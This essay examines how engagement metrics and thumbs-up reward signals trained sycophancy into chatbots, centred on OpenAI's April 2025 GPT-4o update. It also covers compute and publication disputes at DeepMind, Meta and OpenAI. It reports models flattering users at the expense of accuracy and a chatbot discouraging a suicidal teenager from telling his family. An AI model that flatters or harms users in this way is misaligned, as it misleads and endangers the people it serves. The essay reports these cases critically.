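Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested this way after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth of engagement and 19.4 percent in depth. The share of cases in which characters broke their instructions also fell, from 26.6 percent to 5.8 percent. The team knew that a reward model can learn unwanted preferences, such as a preference for long replies, so it removed pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis.

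The people who did this work were researchers, one of them from FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. They adopted a product goal and pursued it with research methods. Users' reactions influence both the training and the final test, so the test is poorly suited to catching a mistake in the choice of goal. If people click thumbs-up for the wrong reasons, the model will be trained to exploit those reasons, and the A/B test will show a success.

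Suppose, for example, that a company gives each of two versions of a chatbot to 10,000 people, who all ask for advice once and rate the answer. In 8,000 of each version's conversations, the answers are equally good. In the other 2,000, the user has quarrelled with a friend and is in the wrong. Version A explains this tactfully, while version B assures the user that the friend is to blame.

| | Version A | Version B |
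|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from the 8,000 other users | 80% | 80% |
| Thumbs-up from the 2,000 users in the wrong | 50% | 80% |
| Thumbs-up from all 10,000 | 74% | 80% |
| Conversations with bad advice | 0 | 2,000 |

Version B wins by six points. With groups this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of much more than one point, so the company can be confident that users prefer version B. A larger test would only make it more confident. If people also return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them, the retention figures will seem to confirm the ratings.

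A measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. Ratings may have been a fair guide to quality before the company trained on them, because users mostly prefer right answers to wrong ones. But training reinforces anything that raises the rating, and agreeing with the user is often an easier way to raise it than being right.

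The bad advice in the example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether people reward it. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined being in a quarrel in which human judges had found them in the wrong, then read a chatbot's reply that either took their side or did not. In another, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot made either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, participants given sycophantic answers rated them about 9 percent higher and were more willing to use the chatbot again. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 percent for the imagined quarrels and 10 percent for the real ones.

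These results are questionnaire answers, and participants may have acted differently later. No outside judges assessed the real quarrels either, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The finding about ratings, which is the part that matters for an A/B test, does not depend on whether they were right.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their chatbot gave the most useful advice. A company may therefore choose a different version of a model if it asks users which one they like than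 if it asks which one helped.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to it since May 2024, each combining many small changes to its training. The April update was meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. Its changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

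According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The company then A/B tested these on some users. One version, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI also had people talk to each candidate before launch, which it called a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. A member of the team said it had found that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

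OpenAI launched HH anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that it had improved "intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

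OpenAI published two explanations within a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short piece published on 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, adjust its training and system prompts, let more users test versions before launch, and offer a choice of personalities.

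OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and admitted much more. Each training change had looked good on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new signal from users' clicks had probably made things worse, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

According to the second account, some expert testers had said before launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But the offline tests looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the model. OpenAI chose to launch because of the positive signals from users rather than hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and it now called this "the wrong call". None of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, discouraged it.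 Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence against a version is people's impressions. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes try a version on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. How much these promises mean depends on what OpenAI does the next time hands-on testers have doubts about a version that users like.

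### Overruled experts or a missing test

One explanation is that product measures overrode expert judgement. The software developer Simon Willison read the second account this way on the day it appeared, and thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the people who had tried the model (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's account supports him, since it says that users' reactions outweighed a warning. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries agreed, and some said that the return rate was among the figures that favoured HH. OpenAI wrote only that users "liked" the model, though it listed usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure.

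Another explanation is that the researchers had no test for the fault. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made this work part of the launch process. A manager who hears that a version feels slightly off, but sees good results everywhere else, could reasonably think that the testers would get used to it. Companies had also published little on such problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from five AI companies up to March 2025 and found that only 4 percent dealt with persuasion, misinformation, medical use and similar high-stakes problems of deployed models. The share for six leading universities was 6 percent, so academic freedom had not made such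 research much more common.

The accounts conflict over what the testers said. If Model Behavior had a Slack channel about sycophancy before the launch, then someone had identified the problem, even if no one put it in a formal report. OpenAI admits it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Testing for it was also possible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore lacked a test partly because of earlier decisions about what to work on.

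The evidence suggests that product measures won out in the decision on HH, because OpenAI says so and had good reason to say otherwise. The lack of a sycophancy test helps to explain why. The testers who disliked HH had only an impression to set against the percentages in its favour. With a sycophancy score, they could have shown how much worse HH was than the version it replaced.

A score might not have been enough, however. The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI knew about the fault by then, but kept GG because it did not want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, which researchers prize at least as much as product managers do.

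The dispute is also hard to describe as researchers against product managers. OpenAI describes its expert testers as experienced model designers with judgement and taste, which sounds closer to product work than to academic research. The faulty reward signal came from the people who train the models. Turley was overseeing the update, but neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries name the person who made the final decision or say what the senior researchers advised.

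### Harm to users and the pressure to keep them

HH was ChatGPT's default for only a few days, while other flattering versions remained in use through the spring and summer of 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many people would have had a crisis anyway, or whether the chatbot caused any particular one.

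The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions shortly before he died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, in which the plaintiffs allege that the company is legally responsible for the deaths. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but did not concede that this caused Adam's death.

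OpenAI was badly placed to notice such users. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. In its usage figures, someone who talked to a chatbot for hours every day looked like a very satisfied customer. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied such heavy use in late 2024, with a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab, which took part, warns that this correlation does not establish a cause. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that measures success by daily use counts these people among its best results.

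Some staff had seen the danger much earlier. In 2020, OpenAI's model powered Replika, an app in which people created AI friends and often fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

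In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It flattered users less and pushed back against delusions, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange", writing that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose a friendlier personality, after Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

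In the April case, the known facts suggest that OpenAI wanted people to like the update, measured whether they did, and did not look hard enough at why. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users considered sycophancy a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged, while others blamed the training process or users themselves. These beliefs are not evidence of what a company intended.

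OpenAI does not always give users the version they want. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, despite protests from users who were attached to it and found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold. The company had already reversed one attempt to drop the model. The decision probably had little effect on overall usage, since by OpenAI's own count only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people.

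Other companies now test for sycophancy before they look at engagement. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI improves the system prompt of Ash, its mental health chatbot. Clinicians review up to three candidate prompts at a time. The company rejects any that does worse on its offline tests for safety or sycophancy, then compares the rest mainly by how many users return the next day. *SAGE* defends this measure partly by arguing that too few people would otherwise use Ash long enough for anyone to tell whether it helps them. Testing in this order stops a flattering prompt from winning on popularity only if the sycophancy test detects the flattery.

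## Who chooses the research and gets the computing power

A company that tells its researchers what to work on can keep them on whatever is most likely to earn money. It also has to pay them more, because most scientists prefer to choose for themselves. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) worked out when directing researchers is worth the extra pay. They compared universities with companies, but their reasoning also applies to two groups inside one company, one that chooses its own research and one that is told what to work on.

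### When direction pays

Suppose a product needs several stages of research and is worth nothing unless every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability $p$, or an alternative approach that does nothing for the product. After studying the problem, she will find the practical approach more interesting with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise the alternative.

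A free scientist does what she prefers and accepts a salary of $R$. A directed scientist must always take the practical approach, and if she prefers the other, having to do so is as bad for her as losing an amount of money $z$. Neither she nor her employer knows her preference when she signs the contract, so she asks for an extra $(1-\alpha)z$ to cover the risk.

Let $N$ be the value of reaching the next stage or, at the last stage, the value of the finished product. The expected profits are then:

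$$\text{with freedom: } \alpha pN - R$$

$$\text{with direction: } pN - R - (1-\alpha)z$$

The second minus the first is $(1-\alpha)(pN - z)$, so direction is better when $pN > z$. The probability $\alpha$ affects the size of this difference, but not which of the two is better. Direction only makes a difference when the scientist would have chosen the alternative approach, and in those cases the company gains $pN$ and the scientist loses $z$.

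In a hypothetical example, a product worth 200 million dollars needs three stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. A free scientist earns 100,000 dollars and would choose the practical approach four times out of five. Being forced into it when she would choose otherwise is as bad for her as losing 500,000 dollars, so a directed scientist earns 200,000 dollars. The calculation works backwards from the last stage because the value of each stage depends on the ones after it.

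| Stage | Value of success | Profit with freedom | Profit with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 200,000 | 15,900 | 19,800 |
| Second | 19,800 | 1,484 | 1,780 |
| First | 1,780 | 42 | −22 |

At the third stage, directing the research is worth almost $4 million, and the higher salary hardly matters. At the first stage, success is worth only $1.78 million, because two uncertain stages still lie ahead. A tenth of that is less than $500,000, so it is better to leave researchers free. A company that insisted on directing all three stages would expect to lose money, so it would never start.

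Aghion and colleagues prove that the stages in which researchers are free should always come before the stages a company directs, even if some later stages are riskier than earlier ones. Directing research too early can also make success less likely, because a company that pays higher salaries hires fewer people. In one eight-stage example, the best plan gives researchers freedom in the first three stages, and the project has a 7.8 percent chance of success. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4 percent. The example exaggerates the difference by assuming that academic scientists cost nothing.

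In another version of the model, the alternative approach sometimes opens up new lines of research, which may together be worth more than the original product. A company that has to pay salaries for directed research still ignores these lines, because each is so far from the market that it would lose money at the start.

Aghion and colleagues doubt that scientists can rely on a company's promise to give them freedom in the early stages of research and orders only later. They point out that a manager has to understand the research before she can direct it, which takes effort. While the work is far from a product, she may not make that effort, so the scientist is free in practice. As the work becomes more valuable, the effort becomes worthwhile and the manager steps in. The economists mention Google as a company that gave some of this freedom, reportedly by letting some employees spend one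 day a week on their own research. They argue that only an institution like a university, whose administrators do not profit from the results, can commit to leaving scientists alone.

### Where AI research departs from the model

Salaries are the only cost in the model, but AI researchers also need compute. Suppose the scientist in the first stage above needs 50,000 dollars' worth. She needs the same amount whether she is free or directed, so freedom is still the better choice, but the added cost turns the expected profit of 42,000 dollars into a loss of 8,000, and nobody will fund her. Real experiments on large AI models cost far more. Early research is therefore likely to depend on a company that can afford to lose money on it.

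Managers can also direct research without giving orders, through how they allocate compute. Aghion and colleagues imagine a manager who buys laboratory equipment that suits only one kind of experiment. Similarly, a researcher who is free to study anything, but gets only a hundredth of the processors her idea needs, will probably study something else.

The model depends on managers knowing which approach is practical. AI companies have repeatedly misjudged how far an idea was from a product. Google's researchers invented the transformer, for example, but OpenAI built a popular chatbot on it. Companies can also direct people firmly towards the wrong product, as some of DeepMind's engineers say Google did.

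Some research mainly benefits people outside the company. If a safety team prevents a model from harming strangers, the company gains only insofar as the harm would have lost it customers, made it pay damages or mattered to it for its own sake. The value $N$ of that work to the company can therefore be small even when its value to society is large. A company that directs its research would then steer researchers away from such work at every stage, even close to completion.

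### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Until 2023 Google had two large AI laboratories. Jeff Dean, a prominent Google engineer, co-founded Google Brain in California in 2011. Its approach was close to the "hybrid" research that Google managers described in 2012. DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis ran from London, kept more distance from products. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do exploratory research without worrying much about revenue.

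According to British company filings, DeepMind spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses in the five years to 2024. It recorded more than $7.8 billion in revenue, all from other parts of Google, which paid for its technology. The money helped produce AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for which Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. DeepMind gave AlphaFold to scientists for free, and it has never been a significant source of revenue for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

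DeepMind's leaders wanted a firmer guarantee than Google's goodwill. When Google reorganised under Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis tried to make DeepMind a separate company within the group, people familiar with the attempt told Reuters. Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat, objected that AI was too strategically important and that DeepMind's only customer was Google. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, Hassabis and other leaders told staff that they planned to break away. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the separation talks, in which DeepMind's founders had proposed, among other things, a legal structure like those non-profits use.

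Several people familiar with the effort told Reuters that Hassabis thought only a laboratory detached from Google's profit motive could make sure AI was developed responsibly. He may also have had other motives, since independence would have given him more power. Google said only that DeepMind had looked for the best structure to achieve its goals and that this naturally changed over time. In the economists' model, a company can't give the kind of binding commitment DeepMind was asking for. Google also had more to lose by giving it as AI came closer to its main business.

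After ChatGPT's success, Google merged the two laboratories in April 2023 into one division, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive and Dean as chief scientist. The merger ended their competition for the same processors. It also gave Hassabis authority over Google's main AI research, on condition that he build the company's commercial models, called Gemini. The division put new limits on what its researchers could publish, as the next section describes.

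In June 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the additional post of chief AI architect. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reports from Pichai's memo that Kavukcuoglu would answer directly to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu now had senior roles in both research and products, and could reach Pichai without going through DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

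### The leadership change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis would stop running the division. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to develop drugs. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and nobody became chief executive. Dean left the same day to start a company with three well-known colleagues. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

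Alphabet gave Reuters no details of what had led to the moves. Reuters' report that day, carried by The Indian Express, repeated as background that people who had worked with Hassabis thought he often put scientific pursuits ahead of making money for Google. Three of them had told Reuters in 2025 that he treated a Nobel Prize as one of DeepMind's business objectives. Reuters had also reported that year that he gave little priority to an AI project for financial trading, which DeepMind first discussed with BlackRock, a large asset manager, and then pursued alone. Google did not comment on that project. Hassabis's allies inside the company denied that he neglected the business or cared too much about distant goals.

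The record partly supports the allies. Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, when Hassabis was still chief executive. However, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites five people who said that Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development more than a year before the August announcement. Neither the credit for Gemini 3 nor the blame for what followed therefore belongs to Hassabis alone.

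*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said that nobody had pushed him out. They said he had been handing work on Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. The memos are consistent with this. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role in which Hassabis could concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that the next steps were critical for humanity.

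These accounts are compatible. Hassabis may have wanted to leave a job that had become mostly about products, and executives who wanted more products may have been glad to see him go. Semafor's sources and Google's memos mainly describe his wishes, and Google had to reassure staff and investors in those memos. Reuters' sources describe his effect on the business, and some of them may have lost arguments with him. The accounts don't show whether he could have stayed if he had insisted.

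The sources also disagree about how the change affected DeepMind's independence. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that the rest of the company was partly absorbing the laboratory. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and that Hassabis and many other leaders would remain in London. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View the previous year and was the last of Gemini's leaders still at Google.

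At a staff meeting the next day, the leaders announced that several teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate organisation, according to two of Cai's sources. The teams were nontechnical, so their move is weak evidence about who chooses the research. The departed leaders' projects are better evidence. Three sources told Cai that people working under some of these leaders had had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to them. Google can formally keep its promise of research autonomy, with Kavukcuoglu deciding instead of Pichai, and still end these projects.

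### Who gets Google's chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units, but does not have enough of them. DeepMind needs chips to train models, while Google Cloud rents computing power to other companies and earns much of Google's AI revenue. One of Cai's sources said that DeepMind and Cloud had argued over the chip supply and that Cloud's senior leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the tension. Kavukcuoglu had already been Cloud's main contact at DeepMind. In Reuters' report of 5 August, another person with direct knowledge said that Cloud's leaders welcomed the appointment because they expected Gemini to become more product-oriented.

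People without formal authority can also influence who gets the chips. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, no longer has an executive title, but according to one of Cai's sources, he has used his standing to push resources towards particular research, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. At an April 2026 town hall, he told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster. Google declined to answer questions about his involvement. Brin wanted ambitious research to help Gemini compete.

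By August 2026, Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed several release dates, and Gemini was behind its competitors at writing software. Google acknowledged to Nolan that it needed to improve at coding. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals were working on coding. The engineers who spoke to Nolan did not blame researchers for preferring science to products. Two of Cai's sources said that too little compute and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders had left coding short of resources. If the engineers are right, Google had directed its researchers towards products but misjudged how much coding would matter.

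Google's position improved within months. At the end of November, Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reported that Google had released four new Gemini models, which again competed with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu told Stephen Morris of the Financial Times that being at the frontier was "priority zero". *DeepMind: Our AI Models Develop Themselves* (Morris, 2026), which the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic, reports that in the same interview he conceded that Hassabis's priorities had shifted away from research on leading language models, but said that DeepMind's strategy had not changed.

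The recovery is poor evidence that the August change worked. Kavukcuoglu told Morris that nothing had changed overnight, and that DeepMind had chosen the right investments six or seven months earlier. That would have been in April or May, when Hassabis was still chief executive. The new arrangement may have helped DeepMind finish the models faster. Its effect on research unrelated to Gemini would take years to show.

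### Meta's research laboratory

Researchers at FAIR, Facebook's laboratory, had as much freedom as any in industry, but the company increasingly built its products without them. FAIR developed Llama, the company's first widely used language model, and released it to other researchers in February 2023. That month Mark Zuckerberg created a separate product group for generative AI, which took over the later versions of Llama.

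FAIR's researchers could therefore continue with long-term work, but another group was responsible for the model that the company cared about most. In April 2025, Fortune quoted insiders who thought the laboratory was "dying a slow death". LeCun, its founder, told the magazine that it was more of "a new beginning", because FAIR could return to ambitious research while others worked on products. Both views could be right, since a laboratory that loses responsibility for an important product may have more freedom but less claim on the company's processors.

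Llama 4 disappointed outside developers in the spring of 2025. Zuckerberg responded by hiring Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, to run a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR became part of it. Zuckerberg also appointed Shengjia Zhao, from OpenAI, as the new organisation's chief scientist and said that LeCun would remain chief scientist of FAIR.

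In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the new organisation. It cut staff from FAIR and from teams that worked on AI products and computing infrastructure, but spared the new group that was training its leading models. Wang told staff in a memo that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would have more responsibility. The cuts favoured one large research project over both FAIR's many smaller ones and the older product teams, so they did not simply put products ahead of research.

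LeCun confirmed in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works. In his announcement he thanked Meta's leaders and said Meta would be a partner of the new company. He said many uses of his research lay outside Meta's commercial interests. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," he told the Financial Times in January 2026, when asked about working under Wang.

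LeCun's departure fits the economists' model fairly well. His research was far from a product, he disliked being told what to work on, and he could find investors who would let him choose. Meta was betting on language models, which were much closer to the market. The model predicts that a company in Meta's position will give up long-term research that may still be worthwhile for somebody else, so the fit does not imply that Meta chose badly.

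### OpenAI's promise of compute for safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured "to date" to the problem over the next four years.

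OpenAI's public promise of 20 percent of compute for its Superalignment team could be read in different ways. Read literally, it meant 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20 units, or an average of 5 a year. If the company grew until it was using 500 units a year, the team's share would be 1 percent. Someone who remembered only "20 percent" would have expected 100 units a year. The announcement also did not say how much the team would get in the first year or who would settle a dispute about it.

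In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled the promise. Its sources, about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, said that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that the team's share of computing power had never come close to 20 percent. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not published how it divides its computing power.

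Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May. Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike posted a much more critical statement on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and said it would integrate the team's work into its other research. Altman replied briefly that Leike was right, and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. He did not address the complaint about compute.

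Leike's statement is better evidence than most accounts of such disputes, because he gave his name and had led the team. But he had also lost the argument, and he joined Anthropic, a competitor, less than two weeks later. He supports Fortune's sources on the shortage, though his word "sometimes" is weaker than what they described, and he gave no percentage. Based on these accounts, the team probably got less computing power than it had expected, but they do not establish that OpenAI broke its literal promise, which still had three years to run.

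They also do not show that product managers took the processors. OpenAI needed computing power both to serve ChatGPT's users and to train its next model, so safety researchers were competing with researchers who wanted a more capable model as well as with product managers. The company's leaders had to choose among the three groups. A better model could help OpenAI impress other researchers and attract customers, whereas much of the benefit of Superalignment's work would have gone to people outside the company, and only if very capable systems arrived.

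### Separate laboratories, merged divisions and new companies

A separate laboratory, such as DeepMind before 2023, protects long projects that a product group would not fund. DeepMind produced AlphaFold under this arrangement. However, a separate laboratory may have little influence on what the company sells, and its funding lasts only as long as the parent company is willing to provide it. Meta let FAIR's researchers pursue their own questions for years, then assigned its most important model to another group.

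A merged division gives researchers more compute and a direct part in the company's main products. This can also help safety, because a researcher who helps build a model can find its faults earlier than one who reads about it afterwards. But research on other subjects then has to compete with the flagship model. Google DeepMind still did more of this other research than its rivals after the merger, partly because leaders like Dean protected it, but the future of that research became uncertain once they left.

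OpenAI tried to protect its Superalignment team by reserving a share of compute for it. Such a share could work if someone outside the competing teams measured it, published the amount and could make the company provide it. The team had no such protection, and resigning was the only way its leaders could try to force the company to deliver the compute.

Other researchers have left to found their own companies. After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and promised that it would have no distraction from "management overhead or product cycles". It raised billions of dollars without a product. Such a company doesn't have to share its processors with a chatbot, but it has to persuade investors, who can stop funding it just as a parent company can. Sutskever said in November 2025 that the plan to build superintelligence before selling anything might change,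 partly because people would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use.

The start-ups founded since then have raised money easily but found it harder to keep people. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in February 2025, raised 2 billion dollars that summer and released its first product, a service for adapting language models, in October. Within its first year, three of its founders had left for Meta and OpenAI. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about 1 billion dollars in March 2026, and its chief executive warned that it would not have a product soon. Investors evidently believe in the founders, but it is too early to judge the companies by their research.

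Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, plans to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. Nolan reports that Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company, his team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. But Alphabet is one of Discovery Loop's founding investors and will supply its computing power through Google Cloud. Dean no longer needs Google's approval for his research agenda, but he still depends on Google for chips, which are in short supply and are also needed for Gemini and Google Cloud's other customers.

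## What researchers may publish

Researchers at AI companies need their employer's permission to publish their work. The companies decide through publication review, an internal check on whether, when, and in what form a paper may appear. University researchers mostly submit their papers directly to a journal or conference, where reviewers from other institutions judge them. Company researchers go through the same outside review, but only after their colleagues have approved the paper for release.

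### How a company reviews a draft

Google's procedure is unusually well documented, because staff described it to reporters in 2020. Authors were supposed to hand in a draft for internal review two weeks before they submitted it elsewhere. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, Reuters, 2020) cites eight current and former employees, who said the standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets.

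That year Google added another round of review for "sensitive topics". Before starting work on software that analyses faces or emotions, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff. Reuters found that the sensitive topics also included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and biases in Google's own services. Google told its staff that even projects that seemed inoffensive increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. It declined to comment to Reuters.

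Each reviewer reads a draft for something different. Suppose a researcher finds that her company's speech recognition system makes twice as many mistakes with one accent as with another. An engineer will check whether the paper reveals how the system works, a lawyer will consider whether a customer could quote it in a discrimination suit, and a press officer will think about how the news might report it. If the company worries about misuse, a security specialist will ask whether the paper would help an attacker, but none of these reviewers has to check whether the finding is true.

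Company reviewers may ask for changes as small as an extra citation. In at least three cases in 2020, Google asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. A senior manager who reviewed a study of content recommendation shortly before publication told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. Authors have little time to argue about tone when a deadline is a few days away. A company can also postpone a paper or ask the authors to withdraw it.

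More reviewers make a refusal more likely, even if each is reasonable. If five people must agree and each independently approves nine drafts out of ten, only 59 percent of drafts get through (0.9⁵). Real reviewers talk to each other, so the true figure may be higher. But they have little reason to take risks, since a company may blame them for approving an embarrassing paper and will hardly ever blame them for blocking a good one.

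### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that ever larger language models harm the environment and pick up biases from their training text. According to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher*, they submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later. Fortune (2020) reported that Google then asked Gebru to withdraw it. By early December she no longer worked at Google.

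Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote in an email to staff that a "cross-functional team" had found that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said, for example, that it discussed the energy large models use but left out later work on making them more efficient. He also complained that the authors had not given reviewers the required two weeks. Dean wrote that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google was unwilling to meet them (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

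Gebru denied that she had resigned. In a tweet quoted in Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*, she wrote that she had asked for "simple conditions" and had promised to respond after her holiday, but that Google had told her team it accepted her resignation. This dispute about her employment is separate from whether Google was right about the paper.

Dean's complaint about the deadline is the easiest part to check. Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employees critical of the company, published figures from the internal review system. Most approvals came just before the external deadline, and 41 percent came after it. If these figures are right, Google did not usually enforce the two-week rule. They don't show how often Google approved a paper when reviewers objected to its content.

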